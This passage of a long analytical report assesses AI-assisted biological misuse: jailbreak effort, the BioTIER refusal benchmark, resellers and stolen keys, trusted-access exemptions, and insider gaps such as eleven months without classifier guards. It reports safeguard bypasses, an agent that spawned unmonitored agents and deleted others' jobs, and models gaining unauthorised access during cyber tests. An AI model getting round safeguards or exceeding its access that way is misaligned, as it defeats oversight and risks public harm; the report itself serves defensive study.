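| Two models released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| One model, on other harmful subjects and on biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |

The first row shows that the effort required rose roughly fortyfold. The testers defeated the earlier model with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the later model. The last row helps explain why jailbreaking can look easy on social media. Developers have concentrated their strongest defences on a few subjects, including biology, so a screenshot of a chatbot saying something offensive is little evidence of how it would respond to a request for help making a weapon.

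More capable models are not necessarily harder to jailbreak. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute attributes most of the progress to the effort that companies put into their defences. Any developer could therefore improve its protection, but a company can also release a very capable model with weak safeguards.

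An ordinary attacker would probably need much longer than the table suggests. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, and its testers may also have inside help. In one collaboration, OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of its safeguards, helpful-only models and access to the reasoning of its monitoring systems, and switched off some defences so that they could test others separately. But the hours in the table cover only finding a jailbreak, and someone who is given an existing one may need far less time and skill.

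Results from 2026 suggest that defenders can get ahead of attackers for a while. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that by January, over 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's newer safeguard, though testers did find narrower ones. In February, the UK institute developed a more powerful, automated attack method.

The institute later found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, but the test did not cover biology. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, so the test result may be out of date.

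Davies expects this contest to continue. His team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have improved, and he thinks developers are far from being able to stop a dedicated attacker.

### Bad answers and sustained help

Some recent tests have counted individual successes instead of looking for universal jailbreaks. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at the networking company Cisco got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five exchanges and obtained information about biological weapons. The tests, which the Wall Street Journal reported in July, covered 15 models from five developers, with success rates from 8% to 88%. According to Digital Trends, Cisco's head of AI threat research, Amy Chang, said to the Journal that someone who keeps trying for long enough can get past any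 model's protections.

Even the low figure is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 57% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. But sustained help is much harder to get. If a jailbreak worked on nine questions out of ten and a project needed 30 answers, the chance of it working on all 30 the first time would be about 4%. A real attacker could retry or look elsewhere for a missing answer, so the true figure would be higher, but success on one question is still weak evidence of success on a whole project.

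Cisco's results are good evidence that safeguards still let forbidden material through. They do not show that the answers were correct, that a novice could use them, or that the same approach would keep working for weeks. The UK institute gives a similar warning about its own results, because a model can comply with a request and still give wrong information.

The Journal found that hundreds of ordinary users had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons since OpenAI upgraded the model in summer 2025. Experts judged some of the answers they reviewed to be dangerously accurate. OpenAI employees said that even high school biology students could follow some of the instructions, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. The company had internally rated the model as high-risk before its release, then lowered the rating that autumn even though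 employees kept finding problematic answers.

These cases came from a live service, so they show that dangerous answers reached the public. The UK AI Security Institute has also seen models answer some malicious requests without a jailbreak. But the number of people who asked doesn't show how many got useful help, and asking is not evidence of a plan. Participants in the laboratory trial also found that instructions that look simple to an expert can be hard to carry out.

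OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to US law enforcement, according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*. No US law requires companies to disclose such queries. A suspension alone does not alert anyone who could investigate whether the user was curious or dangerous. OpenAI told the Journal that its safety measures had become "significantly stronger" and that it tests every model before release.

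SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation in which specialists said that several chatbots had given them detailed, dangerous advice. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". If a model supplies what a person has overlooked, that person needs less expertise to ask the right questions. However, Relman is an expert, and his questions may have drawn out more than a novice's would. The developer added safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient.

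Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. The point about public information is weaker than it sounds, because the novices in the computer-based trial did poorly with the internet alone. There is more support for the claim about real-world harm, as experts told the Times that an attack would still take significant expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions.

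Developers and outsiders do not agree on what counts as a jailbreak. Soon after Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and the company replied that the result was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Without a shared scale, a developer can dismiss a result that an outsider calls a total failure of the safeguards.

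Anthropic has since drafted such a scale for cyberattacks. It rates jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take the attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how much effort they take to use, and how easily someone could discover them. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, however dramatic its output looks. A biological version would need different examples, but the same criteria would distinguish jailbreaks that produce an embarrassing answer from those that give lasting, useful help. The first criterion also comes close to measuring marginal risk.

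### The cost of strictness

A developer could prevent more of the dangerous answers by blocking more biology questions, but public health workers and drug researchers ask many of the same questions as an attacker would. Digital Trends reported that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. OpenAI's executives were reluctant to let their models refuse large numbers of biology questions. Their concern was legitimate, but the Journal's findings suggest that the more permissive approach also had drawbacks.

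Anthropic calls the harmless questions that its guard blocks as a precaution the *safety margin*, and it made this margin very wide when it launched Fable 5. A blocked request goes to a less capable model, so the user may still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while it refined the guard. In August 2026 it narrowed the margin, which reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. The change helped most with ordinary health and classroom questions, but the guard still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

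A good test of safeguards has to count both the dangerous questions that a model answers and the harmless ones that it refuses. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) does this with 542 questions written by specialists. A public model should refuse 398 of them and answer the other 144, which cover harmless biology and general questions close to the boundary of what it should refuse. The researchers, at SecureBio, put each question ten times to 52 models from ten developers.

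Models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the hazardous questions. They differed much less on the harmless questions, where most models answered more than 98% and the lowest score was 76.3%. The models that refused the most hazardous questions also tended to refuse the most harmless ones, but these were largely questions near the boundary between the two, rather than questions about biology in general.

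BioTIER shows that many models answer hazardous questions without being jailbroken. The least cautious model answered 379 of the 398 questions, and only ten were reliably refused by all 52 models. BioTIER does not measure resistance to jailbreaking, because the researchers asked each question directly and did not try to get round refusals. It also does not check whether the answers were correct. The most permissive models were mostly older, smaller or open-weight, so their help may be less useful. Still, one company's strict safeguards do little good if a person can get an equally good answer from another company's model.

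Even the four most cautious models answered some hazardous questions, and nearly half of those questions came from a single theme, which most of the other models also handled badly. Marshall and colleagues did not name the theme publicly. Companies can easily miss a shared weakness like this when each tests alone, and an outside test gives all of them a chance to fix it.

Scores can change within weeks. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four leading models in July, one model's refusal rate on hazardous questions had risen by 28 percentage points, two models' rates had fallen by 15 and 12 points, and the fourth's had barely changed. All four still answered almost the same share of harmless questions, so the model that improved did not become much less useful to legitimate users, at least on these questions.

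SecureBio now runs the test regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless questions on October 29 and 56.7% a week later, while refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones both times. Over roughly the same period, the share of hazardous questions that another company's model refused fell from 88.5% to about 80%. Both shifts came from changes to the safeguards around the models, so a safety report published at launch may soon be out of date.

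The improvement in Opus 5.5 suggests that developers can remove some unnecessary refusals without answering more questions that are openly dangerous. It is less clear whether they can do so without making jailbreaks easier. A safety margin exists partly to catch dangerous requests that look harmless, and a test of direct questions would not show whether narrowing the margin had let more of those requests through.

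BioTIER probably also understates how much safeguards hinder scientists. Of the 398 questions that a public model should refuse, 149 concern research that SecureBio thinks verified scientists should be able to discuss. If a model refuses to answer one of these questions for a virologist, the test counts the refusal as correct. Adjusting the public guard alone cannot fix this, because the model may need to refuse the same question from a stranger. The developer has to know who is asking, which is why companies exempt some users from the guard.

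## Can people use accounts and permissions not meant for them?

People regularly get AI accounts that the developer did not mean them to have. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform, but the operator was back within days. An ordinary account has the usual safeguards, however the user got it. An attacker would gain much more from a permission that relaxes those safeguards, such as those developers give to vetted biologists. None of the biological cases that Anthropic has published involved such a permission.

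### What companies restrict, and why

Anthropic offers its models only in certain countries. Companies set regional limits partly to comply with trade and sanctions law and partly to keep their best systems away from hostile governments. The limits are crude because a person's location is weak evidence of why they are asking a question. They block hospital researchers as well as weapons scientists, and either may then turn to a reseller, whose account is all the developer can see.

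Trusted access depends on who the users are and where they work. It gives vetted users of Claude Mythos 5.2 fewer restrictions rather than a more intelligent model. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on one set of scientific research tasks, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

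Companies make these exceptions because much of biology is *dual-use*, meaning that the same knowledge can be used to help or harm people. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug whose development began with toxic components of snake venom. When a developer grants an exception, it gives up some of its automatic blocking and must rely on its judgement of the user being correct.

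An exemption from the classifier guards removes more protection than a more permissive setting does, because no guard blocks the model's answers to the customer in real time. Anthropic grants exemptions to customers whose legitimate work requires them, after staff have vetted each customer manually.

Some business customers also have an agreement called *zero data retention*, under which the developer does not store their conversations. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms want this because storing their data with a supplier can break privacy rules, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic has to approve each agreement, and it can still store conversations where the law requires it or where it needs to combat misuse. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. So Anthropic may know that a classifier flagged an account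 but not have the conversation that would show why.

The missing records matter most when someone spreads a project over many questions that look harmless one at a time. For this reason, Anthropic announced that from June 9, 2026, business customers with zero-retention agreements would have to accept some storage to use its most capable class of models. Consumer accounts were unaffected because the company already stored their conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company called 30 days of storage "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic expected customers to dislike the rule and thought it could lose business to competitors without one.

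Customers objected to data retention. In August, OpenAI previewed a safety system that would let eligible business customers keep zero retention. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a compromise in which records stay in cloud storage controlled by the customer, where automated monitoring checks them. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention. Thirty-day retention remains the default for Mythos 5.2, with a temporary exception for some vetted cybersecurity customers.

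Leaving the records with the customer should work well for a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee. It may work less well if the customer itself is misusing its access, for example by quietly reselling it.

### Resellers and stolen keys

Software usually connects to a hosted model with an *API key*, a long code that works like a password. Anyone who copies the key can use the model in the owner's name and at their expense. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes criminals who stole such keys during a series of break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

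Resellers gather large numbers of fraudulent or stolen accounts and sell access to people who cannot buy it directly or prefer not to. In one distillation campaign, the customer had a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned them, the customer quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Reseller networks often serve several organisations at once, so a ban aimed at one customer can disrupt others, but new accounts soon replace the old ones.

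A reseller would be a poor choice for someone planning a biological attack. If the account is an ordinary one, the classifier guard still checks every request. Anthropic also found that resellers often secretly save their customers' conversations and that some sell the transcripts. Anyone who lives in a supported country can open an account directly, so for many would-be attackers a reseller adds only a little anonymity.

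A key belonging to an exempt organisation would be far more useful to an attacker, because it could give access to a model without the guard. Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked keys and, in particular, for markets that sell keys from exempt organisations. In February 2026 Anthropic judged it "unlikely, though not implausible" that an attacker would exploit an exemption, based on its vetting, its monitoring of how trusted customers use the models and the security it requires of them. It has not published an estimate of how often keys leak.

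### Five cases from 2026

The September threat report describes five cases in which people got round Anthropic's regional limits and used Claude for research that, in the company's view, could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish evidence of this kind about its own platform. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries because the people involved are working scientists, and it wrote of them, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

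| Who sought access | What the classifier guards did | Help that Claude gave | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A platform serving dozens of life scientists, many with links to civilian or military institutions | Blocked work on a grant application | None on the application; later, editing of research documents | Bans in May; the operator returned within days |
| A researcher at a credible institution | Kept the work off the stronger models | Mostly clerical, by Anthropic's estimate | A ban |
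| One customer of a reseller, writing for a state-associated laboratory | Did not block the work | A complete draft of a grant application | A ban |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | Let most of the work through | Computational research | A ban in May |
| A researcher in a national research programme | Let most of the work through | Computational research and progress reports | A ban in May |

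In the first case, according to Anthropic, the guard stopped every exchange connected with the grant application, but the company investigated anyway. Although the application presented the researchers as civilians, they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic banned the accounts, then worked with partners to shut down the networks that had carried the traffic, and informed government authorities and the other AI companies affected.

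None of this stopped the platform for long. Within weeks the operator was developing it again under new identities, and its customers kept reaching Claude through services that stored no conversations. The operator also arranged for other companies' models to handle biology questions that Claude would refuse, and Claude wrote much of the code. Meanwhile the research went ahead. Anthropic concluded from the later documents that the project had grown beyond a funding proposal. The guard had limited Claude's contribution, but could not limit the scientists' work in their laboratory or with another company's model.

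The researcher in the second case exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about the scientific literature, study design, data analysis and writing up results. The researcher used only Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the safeguards on the stronger ones blocked the subject. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, and much less than a more capable model would have given. That is plausible given the models' test scores, but the estimate rests on Anthropic's own reading of conversations that nobody outside the company can examine. The project was also at an early stage, so there were no results to check the estimate against.

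Claude gave more substantial help in the third case. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had Claude Opus 5 write an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistics and contingency plans. The guard did not intervene because the proposal described research with a legitimate use. Claude did part of the scientific thinking, although a grant application is still a long way from an experiment.

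The safeguards allowed most of the work in the last two cases by design. Anthropic designed them to keep novices from getting help with known weapons of catastrophic potential, and these users were trained scientists working on new compounds, largely for stated medical purposes. One of them told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain materials vague in quarterly progress reports. Anthropic treats this as a warning sign, and it may be one, though scientists also have ordinary reasons to be guarded about unpublished work.

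### Scientists, not novices

The demand in these cases came from working scientists with links to state institutions. Most safety testing focuses on novices, who need much more help than a scientist looking for faster analysis or a better research plan.

The five cases are weak evidence of how many novices are trying. Anthropic chose them for being notable rather than typical. A novice in a supported country would not need to get round a regional limit, and would be unlikely to attract an investigation into state-linked research. Hundreds of ordinary ChatGPT users have asked about poisons and biological weapons, which shows at least some curiosity outside the profession. The cases are better read as evidence that state-linked scientists want American models enough to break the rules to use them.

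Anthropic examined 30 days of Claude use associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic is concerned that researchers connected with these states routinely evade its controls, often knowing that their work could have harmful uses. It does not regard the cases as evidence that Claude has brought a biological attack closer.

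The guards' main difficulty is that they have to judge a request by its wording, and a dual-use request can be worded identically whether the purpose is a vaccine or a weapon. A careless attacker may state a harmful aim, but a competent one has no reason to. The scientist making the request may not know the aim either. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If one of them had described the purpose of an experiment to a chatbot, they would have unknowingly given it false information.

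Investigators can do better than a guard because they can look beyond the request to the institution, the source of funding, the account's history and the pattern of questions over several weeks. In the first case, the combination of the subject and the military institute worried Anthropic. This is a good argument for keeping some records. Using this information also means that a private company is forming opinions about which countries' scientists are suspicious.

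Reuters reported that the findings "met some skepticism", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. Outsiders cannot easily check them because Anthropic withheld the details they would need. Withholding those details was reasonable, since naming scientists who may have done nothing wrong could endanger them. However, the stated reason for the bans in the last two cases was that the users were in unsupported regions, which Anthropic can establish much more firmly than a link to weapons.

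In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press report published by WDBO, Cornell University computer scientist John Thickstun said companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI were in the uncomfortable position of making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. An AI company can cut off a foreign laboratory under its terms of service, whereas a government agency would normally have to act under a law and might have to defend the decision in court.

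### Is trusted access the answer?

Anthropic concluded from the cases that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. Safeguards would continue to block the most dangerous material, while scientists who could show a legitimate need would get access to the rest. The company would check applicants' institutions as well as their accounts, and keep enough data to notice misuse. Anthropic had adopted much of this policy before it published the cases, so the cases support the policy more than they explain why Anthropic chose it.

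Anthropic's current programme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives life science professionals access to Mythos and other Claude models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program offers a less restricted version of the company's services to selected institutions that already have a service agreement. OpenAI considers an applicant's governance, biosafety and security controls, among other things. It admits that its standard safeguards can cause considerable difficulty for researchers doing beneficial work. Google DeepMind also monitors account activity, according to The Irish Times, but less is public about how its trusted access programme works.

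Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that AI companies running these programmes could "piggyback on" the protocols that pharmaceutical companies already have for handling dangerous biological material. This makes sense as a way of choosing whom to trust, because a company that already keeps track of its hazardous samples has trained staff, a safety office and a reputation to lose. But the protocols deal mainly with physical material kept in a particular building, whereas a stolen password can be used from anywhere.

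The approach also favours large institutions. A drug company has lawyers and security staff to deal with an application, while a small university group may have neither. Independent researchers may have no institution to vouch for them. Trusted access would probably not have helped the scientists in the five cases, who were in regions that Anthropic does not serve and so would still have had a reason to use resellers. The benefit is more indirect, because a developer can keep the public guard strict with less harm to research once legitimate scientists have another way in.

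How much risk the programmes add depends partly on how many people have permissions. Anthropic's February risk report gives the most detailed public figures. One major life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifier guards, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions. Anthropic was also willing to give unguarded models to any number of authorised US government users with Secret or Top Secret clearance. Millions of people hold such clearances, but authorised users can reach the models only from approved locations on isolated government networks, so a thief could not use a stolen password from home.

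Every vetted account is also a target for thieves. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that thieves had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting into any particular exempt account in a given year. If break-ins were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 3% with 300 accounts and about 63% with 10,000. In reality, accounts at the same company share security systems, so there might be no break-ins for years, and then a single breach could expose hundreds of accounts.

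A stolen account would still have to reach someone who wanted to use it for a biological attack. Most thieves want money or free computing, and may never realise that a key comes with a biology exemption. The owner might also notice the theft and cancel the key before a long project was finished. For these reasons, the risk is probably much smaller than one would expect from the number of exemptions alone, though the reasons are weaker if a trained scientist could get what they lacked from a single session.

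In November 2025 Anthropic stopped granting exemptions to large organisations as a whole. It still reviews the organisation's security, but now exempts only employees who can show that they need an exemption. It also began to consider whether an organisation's work or planned use of Claude could substantially increase the overall risk. Both changes reduce the number of accounts worth stealing. The 10,000 exemptions are therefore a maximum, and far fewer people may be using them. But Anthropic expected to grant more exemptions over time, and said its process would have to keep improving as it did.

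Vetted users are harder to monitor than the public. A series of detailed virology questions may be enough to raise an alarm when it comes from a stranger, but such questions are routine for a vetted virologist. A thief using the virologist's account could ask much the same things, so the developer has to look for other signs that someone else is using it. The customer's own security is therefore especially important, and the developer can set requirements for it but does not run it.

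Contractors as well as customers have unguarded access. The Next Web described about five times as many contractor accounts as there were exemptions at the life sciences company. Vetting also offers little protection against a person whose credentials are genuine. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters case, worked at a defence laboratory and had a good professional reason to ask about anthrax. A programme that checked his employer and field of research would probably have let him in.

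## What could employees and contractors do?

Some of the people who build and test AI models are in a position like Bruce Ivins's, because their work involves asking dangerous questions and using models that the public never sees. The company may already have removed the safeguards from the models they use, whereas an outsider would have to defeat those safeguards or use somebody else's permissions.

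### What insiders can use

Developers have good reasons to keep helpful-only models. If a model refuses to answer questions about virology, testers cannot measure how well it can answer them. Developers also need examples of dangerous conversations to check that their classifier guards work. Some users of these models work for outside organisations, such as Deloitte and the UK AI Security Institute.

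Insiders also get new models early. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of the company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), before a small group of outsiders received it. Other models are never released. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which the company does not plan to release. According to The Next Web, Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a public release.

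Early access probably matters less for biological misuse than missing safeguards. Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, with a wide margin of error. Zvi Mowshowitz equates that to about a month of progress, though he suspects the true lead is larger. The index does not measure biology specifically, but a person who wanted help with a weapon would usually gain more from an older model that answered every question than from a slightly better one that refused.

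Monitoring of AI use can be less thorough inside a company than outside it. Anthropic uses Claude models to check much of its staff's AI use after the event, and researchers then read roughly 50 of the most worrying cases a week. These checks are designed mainly to catch a model that deceives its user, sabotages its task or weakens the company's security, so they may miss an employee who misuses an obedient model.

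The checks also leave out some employees and computer systems. Mowshowitz describes a case from the August report in which an employee whose AI use was unmonitored gave an open-ended task to an *agent*, a model that carries out work on its own. The agent had access to very sensitive resources and started further agents, also unmonitored. Staff noticed when it deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. Nobody seems to have meant any harm, but a careful person who did might not have left such an obvious sign.

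### Misuse and theft

An insider could misuse a model by asking it for dangerous help, or steal it by copying its weights. These acts need different permissions. A contractor paid to talk to a model can ask it anything, but usually has no access to its weights. The company can also stop an insider from misusing a model by cutting off their access, but a thief would still have the copy.

Many of the security measures that AI companies describe are meant to prevent theft. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists controls that it was planning or already using in October 2024, including research tools that give no direct access to the weights and a rule that more than one person must approve any access. These measures do not prevent misuse by someone who already has permission to chat with the model. The list also includes broader measures, such as giving each role only the permissions it needs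 and training staff to recognise and report insider threats.

In May 2025 Anthropic publicly amended its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard, which protects against theft, no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Until then, the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. But the largest known gap in Anthropic's protection against misuse opened the same month, and exploiting it took no sophistication.

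### Eleven months without classifier guards

To improve their models, AI companies pay many people to converse with them and judge the answers. Anthropic does this through what it calls human-feedback platforms, where most of the workers are contractors hired by outside vendors.

Anthropic first released a model with classifier guards against biological weapons in May 2025. The guards did not run on any traffic from these platforms until April 2026, according to The Next Web's account of the August report. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

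The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the guards' blocking and the record of what they would have blocked, so nothing reached the staff who review suspicious conversations. The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic could check them later. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the company discovered the problem only after it published its February risk report.

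The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors. Anthropic found that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people with a basic technical background who want to make a known weapon. It also acknowledged that before April 2026, someone with harmful intentions could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

Anthropic had forecast that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available only occasionally, but for eleven months anyone on the feedback platforms could get past the guard without one. Only people with a contract had access, but there were tens of thousands of them.

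Contractors using an ordinary version of Claude would still have had to get past its trained refusals. They would also have had to find out that the guard was off, which they could have done only by asking for something it should have blocked.

### What the review found

To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 go through every message sent on the platforms during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk for biology. Anthropic then sorted these by source, and staff read some of them.

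| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number flagged | Number that staff are reported to have read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | Not stated |
| Deliberate exercises to test the safeguards | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but they did find what Anthropic calls a handful of potentially dual-use conversations. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

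This is fairly good evidence that not many people were openly seeking help with weapons on the platforms. Anthropic checked all the messages instead of a sample, and people read every flagged transcript that had no obvious explanation. However, a model did the initial screening, so the result depends on how many harmful conversations it missed, including any projects that people split into innocent-looking questions.

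The review is less informative about people whose job was to ask dangerous questions. Staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts from testing exercises. If 19 of the 378 (5%) had been misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all 19 about one time in five. There is no sign that any of the 378 were misuse, and it was reasonable to start with the transcripts that nobody could explain. But this meant that a tester with bad intentions would have received less scrutiny.

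About 95% of the flagged transcripts came from Anthropic's own teams or from testing exercises. Ordinary safety work therefore produces far more alarming conversations than misuse is likely to, and a system that sent an alert for each one would soon stop being useful.

The point about short conversations is less reassuring for any contractors with scientific training, who, as with jailbreaks, might need only one good answer.

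### The corrected rating

In a February report, Anthropic rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as very low. It has since acknowledged that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and now rates the risk at that time as low, one step higher.

Anthropic's published risk rating rose between February and August, but the company now estimates that the risk was already low in February. It had underestimated the risk because it overlooked 50,000 users. The higher rating in August therefore does not by itself show that Anthropic's models had become more dangerous.

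Anthropic also raised its separate rating for *misalignment*, the risk that a model acts harmfully of its own accord, from very low to low. That change followed incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, and was unrelated to the contractors.

Anthropic's most important conclusion may be that there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz thinks this is the right thing to worry about. If he heard that somebody had got around the classifiers, he would consider it quite likely that they had found traffic the classifiers did not cover, rather than a clever way through them. Jailbreak tests cannot reveal such gaps, because they measure how well the classifiers work on the traffic they do cover.

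The fix was simpler, and the guards have covered the platforms since April 2026. The date in Anthropic's admission about hiring suggests that the vendors' screening improved at about the same time.

### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

In another incident, in April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key. They had used several models for purposes outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, which the company had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

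According to The Next Web, the flaw was open for several weeks and exposed Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The model was running without its biological classifier guards during that time. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the flaw the same day. Nobody took any weights, reached customers' data or broke into the company's core networks.

Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have used the model for biological weapons. He would worry more that somebody had used it for distillation.

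Bloomberg reported in April that an unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos Preview. Jungco wrote in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that Anthropic was still investigating and that the full extent of the access was not yet clear.

The incident in Bloomberg's story is probably the contractor incident in the August report, since both took place in April and involved the same restricted model. Developments Today's *Anthropic Reviews Reported Access to Restricted AI Model* adds that the group had reportedly used the model since April 7, partly through the access of a person who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Two weeks from that date would fit the exposure period Anthropic later gave.

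The two accounts don't match exactly, though. The press described a group linked to a worker at one contractor, while Anthropic described a few contractors at more than one vendor. The Next Web's account of the August report does not connect the two. Anthropic may have found more people once it started looking, or two similar incidents may have happened in the same month. Two separate incidents would be more worrying, but would also require a bigger coincidence.

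A source told reporters that the group wanted to experiment with new models and had no interest in causing harm. This is plausible, since many people are curious about a model they are not allowed to use. But the source may have had reasons to play down what the group did. Developments Today sensibly points out that the danger of such a weakness does not depend on the intentions of the first people known to have used it.

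The incident also shows that the routes can overlap. The contractors were insiders, but they used a key that was not meant for them, and people outside the company may have benefited. If outsiders can use an insider's access, the number of insiders understates how many people could reach the model.

### Are insiders few and trustworthy?

The usual argument for worrying less about insiders is reasonable for the permanent staff who work with the most sensitive systems. A company has few of them, knows who they are and has checked their backgrounds, and they have a salary and a career to lose. The argument is much weaker for contractors, because there were about 50,000 of them and other companies had checked their backgrounds.

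Even so, most large groups of people contain no would-be bioterrorists. Righetti's rate is fewer than one attempt a year per million capable people. At that rate, even if all 50,000 contractors could make a virus, and most probably could not, the chance that any of them was planning an attack in a given year would be below 5%.

That calculation treats contractors as a random group of people. Somebody might instead apply for the job to get access, and protection would then depend on the vendors' screening rather than on the number of honest contractors. Anthropic admitted that the screening at many vendors could not stop such a person. But the person would still have had to know that contractors' access was worth having, and the public did not learn about the missing guards until August, four months after the repair.

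Insiders differ from people who try to jailbreak a public service in two terms of the formula for added risk. The number of would-be attackers, *N*, is likely to be much smaller among insiders, but the share who gain access, *A*, can be close to one because access comes with the job. A company can reduce *N* by screening people better and *A* by giving fewer of them models without safeguards. Limiting access is the safer choice because screening depends on predicting what people will do.

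There is little public evidence of deliberate wrongdoing by staff, and none of it shows an insider seeking a biological weapon. An OpenAI engineer was arrested in October 2026, and former employees have warned about the company's security, but neither the arrest nor the warnings concerned biology, and the arrest does not establish guilt. Both are reasons to take insider risk seriously in general, but they are weak evidence of how often an insider would misuse a model to help plan a biological attack.

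Carelessness is the better-documented problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and an outside partner's test environment had accidentally given them internet access. A further search, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, traced four such cases to tests built by the same partner.

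Those incidents involved hacking, and the models took the harmful actions themselves. They are still relevant to biology because a developer that lends a tester a model without safeguards also has to rely on the tester's security. Even a trustworthy tester may leave the model exposed to someone untrustworthy.

### What companies could change

The human-feedback gap suggests some fairly simple improvements. A company could run its classifier guards on all traffic by default and require each exception to have a named approver and an expiry date. It could also keep recording alerts when blocking is turned off, since testers sometimes need a model that answers dangerous questions but rarely need the recording turned off too. If the guards on the feedback platforms had worked this way, reviewers could have noticed a problem in days instead of months.

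Alarming questions may be routine for a safety tester, as they may be for a vetted virologist, so reviewers need to know what each person is supposed to be doing. The activity in the Mythos Preview incident was a breach because models were used outside the contractors' assigned work. Comparing activity with assignments would not catch a tester who misused a biology assignment, so a colleague would still need to read a sample of that work.

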